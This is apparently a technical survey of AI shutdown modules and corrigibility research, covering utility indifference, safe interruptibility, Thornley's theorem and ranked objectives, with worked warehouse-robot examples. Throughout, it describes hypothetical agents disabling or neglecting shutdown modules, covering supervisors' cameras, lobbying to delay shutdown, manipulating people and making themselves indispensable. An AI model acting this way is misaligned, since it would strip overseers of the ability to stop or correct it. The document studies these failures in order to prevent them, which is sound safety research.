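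Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a model doesn't have to be accurate if it errs on the side of caution. The speed monitor can work without a measurement of how slippery the floor is, as long as its equations are set for the worst plausible floor. This approach works well for braking distances but less well for pandemics or persuasion, where a model cautious enough to be trusted might rule out nearly everything useful the system could do. On present evidence, the critics seem right about the broadest guarantees, though narrow ones still seem worth having, as supporters argue.

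Dickson's objection has less force against a shutdown module, whose requirement extends only as far as the motor wires. But people want the robot to stop, and even if the module's code is perfect, that depends on the brakes working, somebody noticing the crushed parcels and sending the command, and nobody having unplugged the module.

### Failure on demand

Engineers normally account for parts that break by estimating the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a safety device doesn't work when someone needs it. The dangerous faults, such as a relay that has welded shut, prevent a stop and give no sign until someone tests the module or tries to use it.

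Suppose such faults occur at random at a rate λ, and a technician tests the module every *T* hours and repairs any fault. The chance that the module is broken *t* hours after a test is about λ*t*. It rises from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next, so on average it is

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2.

If a shutdown module has one dangerous fault per million hours and is tested yearly, the average probability that it fails when commanded is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is roughly one command in 230.

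The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*. For functions needed no more than once a year, level 2 covers average probabilities of failure from 0.001 up to 0.01, and level 3 covers those from 0.0001 up to 0.001. The module's 0.0044 falls within level 2, although the standard also sets requirements for the design process and the hardware. Testing monthly would reduce the figure to about 0.0004, within level 3.

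Shared faults limit the benefit of a second module. If either module can stop the robot and their faults are independent, the probability that both fail is about (λ*T*)²/3, or 0.000026 with yearly tests. But the same heat or faulty batch of relays can break both. If 5% of faults affect both modules at once, these faults alone add about 0.0002 to that probability. An error in the program would affect both every time, so a proof is valuable even when there is a spare.

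All these figures assume that faults, such as a relay welding shut, are unrelated to when someone needs the module. But an agent may interfere with the module because it expects a shutdown command, and the agents that people most need to stop may be the most likely to do so.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has disabled the module by the time the command arrives. The probability of failure then rises from 0.0044 to about 0.054, which is more than level 2 allows. Monthly tests barely help because they reduce only the part due to random faults, leaving a total of about 0.05. The agent could disable the module just after a test, or reconnect it just before the next. If it can reach one module, it may be able to reach the spare too.

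The 5% is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real number. It can't be estimated from records of past breakdowns because it depends on this agent's goals and abilities. Better isolation would make interference harder, but proofs about the module's code don't change the agent's reasons for interfering.

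## Removing the agent's reasons to avoid or disable the module

In Carey's game, the faulty agent takes a detour around the button because it expects to earn more that way. A designer could penalise the agent for avoiding shutdown, but Soares and colleagues object to penalties, as they do to restraints, because the agent would still have a reason to search for a way around them. For example, if the warehouse robot loses 1,000 points for cutting the module's wires, it can still wrap the antenna in foil, and if the designer adds a penalty for foil, it can look for another method.

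*Utility indifference* adjusts the agent's rewards so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not someone shuts it down. This is meant to remove its reason to look for ways to avoid or disable the module. Stuart Armstrong proposed the method in a 2010 technical report. According to the entry *Utility indifference* in the online reference work Arbital, it was the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

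### Why a fixed reward for stopping is not enough

In the model used by Soares and colleagues, the agent takes an action, someone presses the shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent takes a final action. (With a module, the press would be a shutdown command.) The designers supply two utility functions. The normal function, U_N, describes the agent's ordinary goal and may be wrong. The shutdown function, U_S, rewards stopping. The simplest way to combine them is to count U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does.

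The designers then have to decide how many points stopping is worth. Suppose the robot expects 40 points from the rest of its shift, and there is a 50% chance that the supervisor will press the button. The robot could spend 4 points' worth of time hiding crushed parcels, which would cut that chance to 10%. It could also spend 4 points' worth of time provoking her, which would raise the chance to 90%. If stopping earns *c* points, its options are worth:

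| Action | Expected points | *c* = 0 | *c* = 35 | *c* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5*c* | 20 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Hide the damage | 0.9 × 36 + 0.1*c* | 32.4 | 35.9 | 37.4 |
| Provoke a press | 0.1 × 36 + 0.9*c* | 3.6 | 35.1 | 48.6 |

The robot works normally only if *c* is between 31 and 41. If manipulation lost the robot 0.4 points instead of 4, the range would shrink to between 39.1 and 40.1. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that too small a reward for stopping makes the agent willing to accept a loss to prevent a press, and too large a reward makes it willing to accept one to cause a press.

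Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same pattern in a simulated car factory run by an agent. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If it doesn't lobby, people press a button after six time steps to end petrol production, and from then on each petrol car loses it 2 points. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for a later press whenever it had any power to delay it. When one round of lobbying could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, people never pressed the button during the factory's 25-step life.

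Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars built after the button press. The agent still lobbied to delay the press at 1.5 points per car, and it lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5. Of the seven values he tried, only 2 points stopped the lobbying, because the agent then earned the same reward per car before and after the press.

A designer can't rely on finding such a number in advance, because the agent's prospects change. If the robot starts the day expecting 40 points whether or not it is stopped, and an unexpected delivery raises what it expects from continuing to 400, it again has a reason to prevent a stop.

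### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues therefore let the balance adjust itself. They use a variation on Armstrong's technique and define the agent's utility as

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f if someone does,

where f is a compensation term:

f = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press].

Here E is the agent's expectation, given its first action. The compensation adds the value the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down.

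Suppose that after a press the robot scores 5 points for stopping safely and 0 for carrying on. It expects to stop, so the compensation is f = 40 − 5 = 35. If someone presses the button, stopping brings 5 + 35 = 40 points and carrying on brings 0 + 35 = 35, so it stops. Before it knows whether anyone will press the button, it expects 40 points either way. If it used 4 points' worth of time to hide the damage, it would expect 36 points without a press, and the compensation would bring it to 36 with one, so it would lose 4 points in both cases. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent will not give up any points just to change the probability of a press.

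This suits a last resort because nobody has to know the right goal. If a missing minus sign means that the robot gets its 40 points from crushing parcels, the compensation uses the same faulty function and still matches those points. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, count this as an advantage of indifference methods in general, which designers can apply to a reward function too complex for anyone to understand.

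The compensation also makes the agent behave, until someone presses the button, exactly like an agent that pursues its normal goal and is certain that nobody will ever press it. Both failures that Soares and colleagues found follow from this.

### No reason to keep the button working

Suppose the robot is writing the program that runs the conveyor belts. Making the program obey shutdown commands would take time worth 0.1 points. The designers have set U_S to −1,000 for a button press that stops the robot but leaves the belts running.

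| | Belts obey | Belts ignore the command |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 39.9 | 40 |
| U_S after a press | 5 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 34.9 | 1,040 |
| Total after a press | 39.9 | 40 |

The robot writes the program that ignores the command. The penalty of 1,000 points has no effect because the compensation fully offsets it. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however large the penalty.

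Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of U_S in the compensation term. Anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the compensation by the same amount, so the agent acts as if U_S did not exist. An agent that can rewrite its own code therefore has no reason to keep its shutdown function. Soares and colleagues say that a later version by Armstrong avoids this failure but produces agents that act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

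Some researchers doubt that any small change will solve the problem, because an agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as before can't also spend time maintaining the module. Utility indifference would remove the agent's incentive to sabotage the module to keep itself running. But the agent would still pull out the module's circuit board if using it elsewhere gained a hundredth of a point of utility.

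### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues illustrate the other failure with a coin toss. The agent's normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin has landed heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The compensation guarantees the same 10 after a press, so the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't make heads more likely, but it causes the agent to be shut down half the time.

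An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might still "manage the news" by committing itself to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people press the button for it.

The same reasoning can make an agent prevent a shutdown, which seems worse for a last resort. Suppose the robot with the missing minus sign receives a load of china on half of its days. It earns 80 points from crushing things on those days and 20 on the others. The supervisor watches through a camera and presses the button whenever she sees it start crushing the china. Only the 20-point days then pass without a press, and the compensation makes the other days worth 20 too. If the robot covers the camera, her decision no longer depends on the load, and the average without a press rises to (80 + 20)/2 = 50, so the robot gains 30 points.

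The robot would still accept a stop on an ordinary day. But it interferes with the supervisor on the days it rates best, which are the worst days for everyone else and the ones when she most needs to stop it. Soares and colleagues warn of this case, describing an agent that tries to alter programmers who would shut it down after what it regards as very good news.

One of several attempted repairs described on Arbital has the agent treat the probability of a press as fixed, say at 25%, so that it has no reason to change that probability. But suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It still gives 75% of the weight to cases where the button isn't pressed, and none of those contain an impact, so it acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%.

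Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, two AI researchers, considered having the agent calculate as if something outside its world had set the button, so that it would learn nothing about the asteroid from the press. This removes its incentive to link the press to the asteroid. Arbital records a suspicion that such an agent would misjudge the real world, where the button is connected to other things. In a real warehouse, for example, a press is good evidence that the supervisor has seen something wrong. Soares and colleagues also thought that similar reasoning might solve the news problem, but that the agent's neglect of the button would be harder to fix.

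### A difference of two hundredths of a point

Carey tried a simple form of utility indifference in the game with a detour around the button state. The agent still has to obey a shutdown order, but shutting down now gives it the reward it would have expected from carrying on from the button state. This reward averages 28 points for the faulty agent, so it no longer expects to lose points from a mistaken shutdown order.

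Carey compared two versions of the game. The agent loses 0.01 points for taking the detour in one version and gains 0.01 points in the other.

| | Faulty agent expects from the button route | From the detour | Human's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour costs 0.01 | 28 | 27.99 | 0.9 with Carey's strategy |
| Detour gains 0.01 | 28 | 28.01 | −0.6 at best |

In the first game, the faulty agent enters the button state and the human can stop it. In the second it never does, so she again can't prevent the 50-point loss when θ is 1. Carey considers a small gain from avoiding the button just as realistic as a small cost, since an agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. He adds that the detour can also represent the agent removing its own ability to shut down, so the same difference of two hundredths of a point can determine whether it keeps that ability.

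One could instead set the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown altogether, including the extra 0.01. But the rule "choose the action with the highest expected reward" doesn't specify what to do when two actions tie, so the agent's choice is often undefined. It might depend on which action comes first in a list, or on a rounding error.

Carey considers letting the human's order break ties. He objects that shutting down would always tie with the agent's best alternative, so the agent would defer to the human in every button state, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. This seems too pessimistic if her order decides only between tied actions. She could then stop the agent or let it follow its best plan, but could not make it follow a worse one, which is close to what a designer would want. A more serious problem is that real agents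 only estimate values, so an error of a hundredth of a point breaks the tie and the human's order has no effect.

### What the later repairs assume

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat shutdown as one case of a wider problem, in which an agent's reward depends on an event that the agent can influence. Their example is a robot that works at the door of a concert venue, where it gives wristbands to visitors who look old enough to drink. It loses a point if it asks for identification. Human staff check one visitor in a hundred, correct any mistake and penalise the robot for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and appearance indicates age correctly two times in three. A robot that gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough earns about 0.5 points per visitor, while one that gives everybody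 a wristband earns 0.99.

One of several proposed remedies rewards the robot for serving visitors who would have had a wristband if it had always checked identification. Nothing the robot does at the door can change who those visitors are. A shutdown version would depend on whether the supervisor would have pressed the button if the robot had followed some default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this doesn't give people control in the actual world. If the supervisor presses the button because of something the robot actually did, they might not have pressed it under the default policy.

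Another remedy is to count only the drinks served to visitors whom the staff have checked. The robot can't influence whom the staff pick and usually doesn't know whom they picked, so it serves everyone as if they had been checked. A shutdown version would count only cases in which a press was certain to happen, or certain not to, whatever the robot did. This leaves people in control, but the designer has to find such cases and make sure the robot can't influence them.

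A third method handles a planned change from one reward function to another. When the change happens, the agent receives a correction equal to the reward it would have expected under the old function minus the reward it expects under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then pursues the old goal fully until the change and the new goal fully afterwards. They also note that deleting the correction would not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no reason to keep it. They suggest altering the formula slightly so that the agent expects a little more reward if it keeps the correction.

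These proofs assume that the agent knows how the world works. If its beliefs are wrong, Armstrong and O'Rourke say, the designer must calculate everything from those beliefs and not from the truth. Suppose the robot expects to earn 40 more points today, but the lorry has broken down and it would earn only 10. The designer must still compensate it with 40 points to keep it indifferent, because with only 10 it would expect to lose 30 by stopping.

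A wrong belief about the lorry does no harm as long as the agent uses the same belief to calculate the compensation. But this means the agent has to calculate the compensation itself, using its own estimate of all the reward it might earn. Engineers therefore can't put the calculation in a small, separate program and verify it on its own. The agent also has to recognise the event. If the robot treats "stop" and "slow down" as the same action, it will calculate compensation for the wrong one.

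Holtman's more ambitious design adds a safety layer to an agent, whatever utility function it maximises, and the agent itself calculates the balancing amount when someone presses the button. Holtman claims that the design meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, including the one about subagents, and gives the agent an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. If he is right, the design solves the problem with the conveyor belts.

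However, his agent has to predict extremely well. In the simulations, it forecasts the future by running a copy of the program that simulates its world, so it is never wrong. His proofs also cover only what he calls non-hostile universes, since a hostile one might contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. A real agent could also fail because of an ordinary mistaken belief. If the warehouse robot wrongly believed that the module was disconnected scrap, an incentive to protect its shutdown system would not stop it from throwing the module away.

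Holtman later described a case where an agent provably meets all five requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like, so the list of requirements may be incomplete.

### Learning from interruptions

The agents discussed so far foresee a shutdown and plan around it. An agent can also learn to avoid shutdown without foreseeing anything, because it receives less reward in places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in a 2016 paper. They worried that a learner might eventually disable the red button that interrupts it, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). They wanted learners that neither prevent interruptions nor seek them.

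According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent is *safely interruptible* if the policy it eventually learns is worth the same whether or not people interrupted its training. The agent should learn how the world works without learning the pattern of the interruptions.

Whether this happens can depend on a single detail of the learning method. Suppose the robot can take two routes to the loading dock. The long route earns 7 points. The short route earns 10 but passes the supervisor's desk, where she stops the robot half the time. When she stops it, it earns nothing.

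*Sarsa*, a standard learning method, estimates the value of each situation from what the agent goes on to do there. From the desk, the robot earns 10 points half the time and 0 otherwise, so its estimate for the short route is 5. The robot therefore learns to take the long route, where nobody can stop it.

*Q-learning*, another standard method, values each situation by the best action available there. The robot learns that stopping at the desk earns 0 and continuing earns 10, so it values the desk at 10 and keeps taking the short route, however often the supervisor stops it. As Arbital explains, Q-learning has a built-in assumption that the agent will always take the best action next, so the agent can't expect an interruption. A similar change easily repairs Sarsa. When an interruption occurs, the program updates its estimates as if the agent had been free to act.

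This argument holds even if the rewards are wrong, which is an advantage for a module meant as a last resort. A Q-learning robot whose reward is missing a minus sign would learn to crush parcels, but not to avoid the supervisor's desk.

The guarantee requires the agent to keep exploring, because it learns by trying things. If the supervisor stopped the robot at the desk every time, the robot would never discover the 10 points beyond. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each interruption therefore takes effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1 as training goes on. A shutdown module, however, has to enforce every command from the first day. Designers could meet both requirements by using ordinary interruptions in training and saving the module for emergencies, which should be rare enough to leave the robot plenty of chances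 to learn.

A larger limitation is that, according to Arbital, Orseau and Armstrong assume an agent that can't reflect on itself or change its own code. They did show how to make even an idealised learner with unlimited computing power safely interruptible if its environment is deterministic. But Q-learning ignores interruptions only because its estimates of future reward leave them out. An agent that also learned to predict the supervisor's behaviour, and planned with those predictions, could work out that the long route is safer.

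### Thornley's theorem

The repairs have different weaknesses, so it is worth asking how general the problem is. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence their shutdown button. The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, and has no effect on what follows a press or the lack of one. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

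- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting the prospect it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between two prospects that it ranks equally.
- It looks ahead, predicts what it would do next in each case, and chooses accordingly.
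- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to tamper with the button.

Given these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

Suppose the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the robot does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the rest of the shift is worth 40 points and shutdown is worth 0, the three options are worth 20, 36 and 4 points, so the robot tries to prevent the press. If it expects to lose 40 points by working, the options are worth −20, −36 and −4, so it tries to cause the press. Tampering carries no penalty in this setting, so a difference of a hundredth of a point between working and shutdown is enough to make the robot tamper, as it was in Carey's game.

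Given the theorem, a designer can either try to build an agent that has no preference either way or give up one of the six assumptions. Utility indifference takes the first route by balancing the rewards, and a newer approach does so by training agents not to compare long runs with short ones. Most of the assumptions are hard to give up, because an agent that doesn't look ahead or prefer better odds will not get much done. The last is the natural one to drop, because people would like an agent to be averse to tampering with its button.

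### Does a request to stop change the answer?

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he argues that the theorem describes the wrong situation because nobody in it has asked the agent to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather do that. He thinks an artificial agent's preferences may also depend on whether someone has made a request. He therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

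A request to stop could change the agent's mind in two ways. People who urgently ask an agent to stop probably have a reason, so the request is evidence in favor of stopping. The agent may also value obedience for its own sake. An agent that cares about what people want will not be indifferent between tampering after a request and complying with it, so Thornley's last assumption fails.

Thorstad's point about evidence is compatible with the theorem. Suppose the robot expects to gain 40 points from carrying on if there is no fire and to lose 10,000 if there is one. If it puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 1,000, carrying on is worth about 0.999 × 40 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 30 points. After an urgent shutdown request, it raises that chance to 5%, and carrying on is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −462 points. It now prefers to shut down, and by Thornley's theorem it will help bring about the shutdown.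 Thorstad's version of the problem allows this.

If a programmer leaves out the minus sign in front of the 10,000, carrying on is worth about 50 points before the request and 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 538 after it. The robot still sensibly concludes that a fire is more likely, but the supervisor's warning now gives it a much stronger reason to continue. An error in the prior can also defeat the reply. If the robot is certain that her requests carry no information, its estimate of the chance of a fire stays at 1 in 1,000 and the request doesn't affect its decision.

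Respect for requests as such is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about fires. A robot that earns 600 points for complying would stop even with the missing minus sign, since 600 is more than 538. It would carry on if the designers had set the figure at 500, or if it thought a fire slightly more likely. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* observes that some methods are more fragile than others when implemented wrongly. By that standard, an agent that values compliance for its own sake is less fragile than one that complies only because of what it infers, though one wrong number can make either fail.

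Thorstad concedes that his reply would be weaker if agents were badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even after people had stated those preferences emphatically. He says that anyone who uses the theorem to argue for existential risk must defend such an assumption. The designer of a shutdown module doesn't have to, because the module has to work even when an agent has these faults.

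The reply also depends on the request coming before the agent acts. A robot can remove the module before anyone has made a request, when it has none to learn from or respect. A correctly specified robot would still have a reason to leave the module alone, because it could foresee that it might learn something useful from a later command, but a robot that treats its supervisor's commands as noise would see no such reason.

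## Giving the agent a small incentive to keep the module

A warehouse robot with utility indifference has no reason to look after its module. Besides scrapping the module for parts, it might let the backup battery run flat, because charging takes a minute the robot could spend on parcels. It might also build a second robot without a module to save a part.

Carey and Everitt (2023) also point out in *Human Control* that utility indifference doesn't necessarily make an agent preserve its shutdown equipment. In their model the agent makes two decisions. The first can affect whether the human asks for a shutdown and whether a shutdown will still be possible. The second, made after the human has or hasn't asked, is whether to comply. To prove that an agent with utility indifference obeys, Carey and Everitt have to assume, among other things, that it will still be able to obey no matter what it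 decided first, which isn't true of a robot that has scrapped its module.

Jessica Taylor's proposal, which Carey and Everitt call *causal indifference*, does better here. The agent calculates as if something outside its world had set the button. It scores each plan once assuming that nobody orders a shutdown and once assuming that somebody does, then adds the two scores. For the robot that programs the conveyor belts, a program that obeys shutdown commands scores 39.9 points without a shutdown and 5 with one, for a total of 44.9. A program that ignores them scores 40 and −1,000, for a total of −960. The robot therefore writes the program that obeys, and it would keep the module's battery charged for the same reason.

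The agent still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed. The protection also depends on the 1,000-point penalty. If a programmer drops the minus sign, the disobedient program scores 1,040 and the robot prefers it.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt also define what a designer should be aiming for. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

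- *Obedience.* If the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down with certainty.
- *Vigilance.* The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would do better on average with the agent stopped.
- *Caution.* Stopping the agent leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline of zero.

A shutdown module can enforce the obedience condition, at least for the machine it controls. The model allows this because the human's instruction can stop the agent directly and override its second decision. The other two conditions depend on what the agent does before anyone gives an instruction.

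Suppose that letting the robot run earns the company 20 points on half of its days and loses 50 on the other half, and that stopping it is worth 0. A supervisor who can tell the days apart stops the robot on the bad ones, so the company averages 10 points a day. If the robot covers her camera, she can't tell them apart, and letting it run averages −15. A vigilant supervisor then stops the robot every day, and the company gets nothing. If she trusts the robot and lets it run, the company loses an average of 15 points a day, even though the module works.

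Caution closes a different loophole, in which the agent makes itself indispensable. Suppose the robot has rearranged the racks so that they will collapse if it stops holding them up, losing the company 60 points. On a bad day, a vigilant supervisor now lets the robot run, because that loses only 50 points, and the company averages −15 again.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent never leaves the human with negative utility on average. The human orders the agent to stop whenever running would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys, so she does at least as well as if she always stopped it. Caution ensures that always stopping it is worth at least zero.

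Carey and Everitt demand obedience to every shutdown order, including those the human would never normally give. They justify this with a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what is good for him, then does the opposite of what he asks. The chatbot shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would score −1 for him, while shutting down would score 0. They prove that obedience and vigilance together protect people from such changes of mind, as long as the change doesn't make the human less vigilant.

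Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that picks the policy with the highest reward among those that meet all three conditions. They acknowledge its weakness, which is that vigilance and caution refer to what the human truly values. A designer who could write those values down could build an agent to pursue them and would have much less use for an off switch. The algorithm is therefore unsuitable as a last resort, which has to work when the description of human values is wrong. Partial substitutes include penalties for large and irreversible effects, and AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan. Carey and Everitt expect some of these to be inadequate because vigilance has to hold with probability one.

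### How large the incentive has to be

The simplest way to protect the module is to pay the agent for keeping it. Let *r* be the reward for keeping the module, *c* what it would cost the agent to remove it, and *g* what the agent would gain by removing it. The agent keeps the module if

*r* + *c* > *g*.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the robot earns 1 point for keeping the module, removal would take time worth 0.1 points, and the circuit board is worth 0.5 points as a spare part. The table shows what happens under various errors:

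| Case | *r* + *c* | *g* | Keeps the module? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| An error multiplies *g* by ten | 1.1 | 5 | No |
| An error multiplies every reward by ten | 11 | 5 | Yes |
| A programmer drops the sign of *r* | −0.9 | 0.5 | No |

The third row shows that the absolute size of the rewards doesn't matter. An error is dangerous when it changes the gain from removal relative to the reward for keeping the module. With these numbers, the incentive fails once *g* is more than 2.2 times its intended value.

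The calculation also assumes that indifference is working, so that *g* contains only the value of the spare part. Without indifference, a robot that expects 40 points from the rest of its shift and a 10% chance of a shutdown command would gain another 4 points by removing the module. Then *g* is 4.5, and the robot removes the module even if nobody has made a mistake. A small incentive can therefore supplement indifference but can't replace it.

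The designer also has to decide what counts as keeping the module. If the software gives the robot its point whenever a signal arrives from the circuit board, the robot can cut the wires to the motors and still get the point, as long as the board keeps sending the signal.

A designer might respond by making *r* much larger. But *r* would have to be about 500 points to still work after an error that multiplies *g* by 1,000, and that is more than twelve times what the robot earns in a shift. Guarding the module would then be worth far more to the robot than carrying parcels, and it might spend its time on repeated checks, as Soares and colleagues feared.

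### When stopping pays too well

Carey shows what can go wrong when the agent gets a large reward for shutting down rather than for keeping the module. He returns to the game in which the agent can detour around the button state and adds this reward, although a shutdown is worth nothing to the human.

Suppose the reward is 100 points, more than the 54 that the faulty agent expects to earn when θ is 1. The faulty agent then enters the button state and shuts down instead of taking the detour, so the human avoids the 50-point loss. But the correct agent can earn at most 2 points by working, so it shuts down too, as it would for any reward above 2. The human's payoff is now zero in every case, compared with an expected 1.45 when the override worked and there was no detour.

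The designer can't avoid this by giving the large reward only to faulty agents, because she doesn't know which agents are faulty. The error also gives the agent an incentive to press its own button, which violates the third of Soares and colleagues' requirements.

### Agents that seek shutdown

An agent that wants to shut down has no reason to avoid its shutdown module. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work out of such a system, people would place obstacles between it and shutdown, then remove them when it had finished its tasks.

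The obstacles can also reveal dangerous abilities. Designers who are worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the system can open only by cracking a cryptographic code. A system that can't crack the code has to work for its shutdown. If it learns to crack codes, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so the designers find out what it has learned. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire.

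They claim two further advantages for shutdown. The first is that it is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computing use below some threshold, and trainers can reward a system for pressing a button. The second is that shutdown ends the system's activity, whereas a system that must make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep making spares and using resources.

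Soares and colleagues had already objected that such an agent would manipulate people into stopping it. Goldstein and Robinson split this into two worries, that the manipulation might hurt people and that people might give in so often that the system is useless. They reply that this is a problem with the obstacles, which designers can correct. If a system that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers can start a new version in which misbehaving doesn't bring shutdown sooner. For example, they could respond to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the system with too little computing power to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. The system would then be shut down sooner if it did its work.

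Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process, then deploying systems with other goals. Users of the deployed systems would not face this kind of manipulation, but they would not have the tripwire either.

The reply works for disturbing pictures, because nobody suffers much while the designers learn from them, but it is weaker for a system that can do serious damage before anyone reduces its computing power. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that effective obstacles are impossible to design, which they concede may be true for superintelligent systems. That is a fair standard for deciding whether the idea deserves more research, but the designer of a last resort needs positive evidence that her obstacles will work.

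The proposal is also sensitive to errors in the one goal it relies on. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a system rewarded for pressing a button may come to value the pressing itself. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing. A possible remedy they mention is to give the system negative rewards for as long as it runs. But if a programmer leaves out the minus sign on those rewards, the system is rewarded for staying on.

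They argue, reasonably, that a plain reward for shutdown should be easier to train than the precise balance between two goals that utility indifference requires. But they concede that their system might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it would not be corrigible in the usual sense.

### Ranking the agent's objectives

A fixed reward for keeping the module fails when an error makes something else worth more. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which also contains the undecidability proof described earlier, tries to prevent this by ranking the agent's objectives. The agent receives five separate scores:

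| Rank | Score | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the estimated probability that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved |
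| 5 | Task | The ordinary reward, always between −*B* and *B* |

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and maximises the total. The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. If *B* is 10 and the smallest penalty the agent can receive for a high-impact action is 0.5, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions. If the agent waits for approval, its total is at worst 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20. If it acts without approval, its total is at best −73 + 42 + 10 = −21, so it waits.

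The paper proves that in a single round, the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and minimize impact, and only then to pursue the task. The proof holds for any task reward between −*B* and *B*. If a missing minus sign means the robot earns points for crushing parcels, it still waits for approval first.

If the bound on task scores fails, the robot may act without approval. Suppose an error lets it score 200 for crushing a pallet. Acting without approval then brings −73 + 42 + 200 = 169, while waiting for a supervisor who refuses brings 73 + 42 = 115, so the robot acts. The designer can prevent this with a short piece of code that caps every task score at 10. Engineers could verify that code separately, which makes this an improvement on a fixed bonus.

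The other four scores still have to be right. If a programmer reverses the sign of the first, the robot never waits. For small errors in learned scores, the paper bounds the probability of a failure by a constant times the size of the errors. With the weights above, the constant is about 3. If the agent plans perfectly and its total is never wrong by more than 0.01, the bound on the failure probability is about 12%. Larger weights would widen the safety margins but also magnify errors in the scores they multiply. The total also has to be nearly right in every possible situation, including untested ones. A dropped minus sign in the deference score shifts the total by up to 146 points, which is far too large an error for the bound to cover.

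The second score is the most relevant to a shutdown module, but the single-round proof barely uses it. The proof assumes that waiting can't damage the switch, so a robot that always waits must preserve it. The definition also has a gap, because it counts every state that follows a human's order to switch off as an "off" state. The switch would therefore count as working even if the order had no effect. A designer would need a separate test of whether the robot had shut down, such as whether the motors lose power. She would also need to change the formula, which penalises any change in the probability that the switch works and so would discourage the robot from repairing a broken module.

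The guarantee is much harder to obtain over many rounds than over one. An agent that cares about later rounds might defer less now to get a higher total reward later. How much it cares depends on its *discount factor*, the number by which it multiplies a reward for each round of delay. Choosing suitable weights is enough only if the discount factor is below one third, and sometimes it must be lower still. At one third, a reward five rounds away counts for less than half a percent of its value. For agents that look further ahead, the paper suggests clipping the rewards. But clipping only the task reward would not be enough once the discount factor reaches one half, because the weight on deference alone then violates the condition.

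The supervisor must still be vigilant. The paper gives an example in which every action is worth −2 to the human supervisor and stopping is worth −1, but she approves whatever the agent proposes. She loses 2 points every time, even though the agent is perfectly corrigible.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, found a way to make an agent accept shutdown for a very small reward, however large its other rewards are. The method changes the agent's existing goal in three steps:

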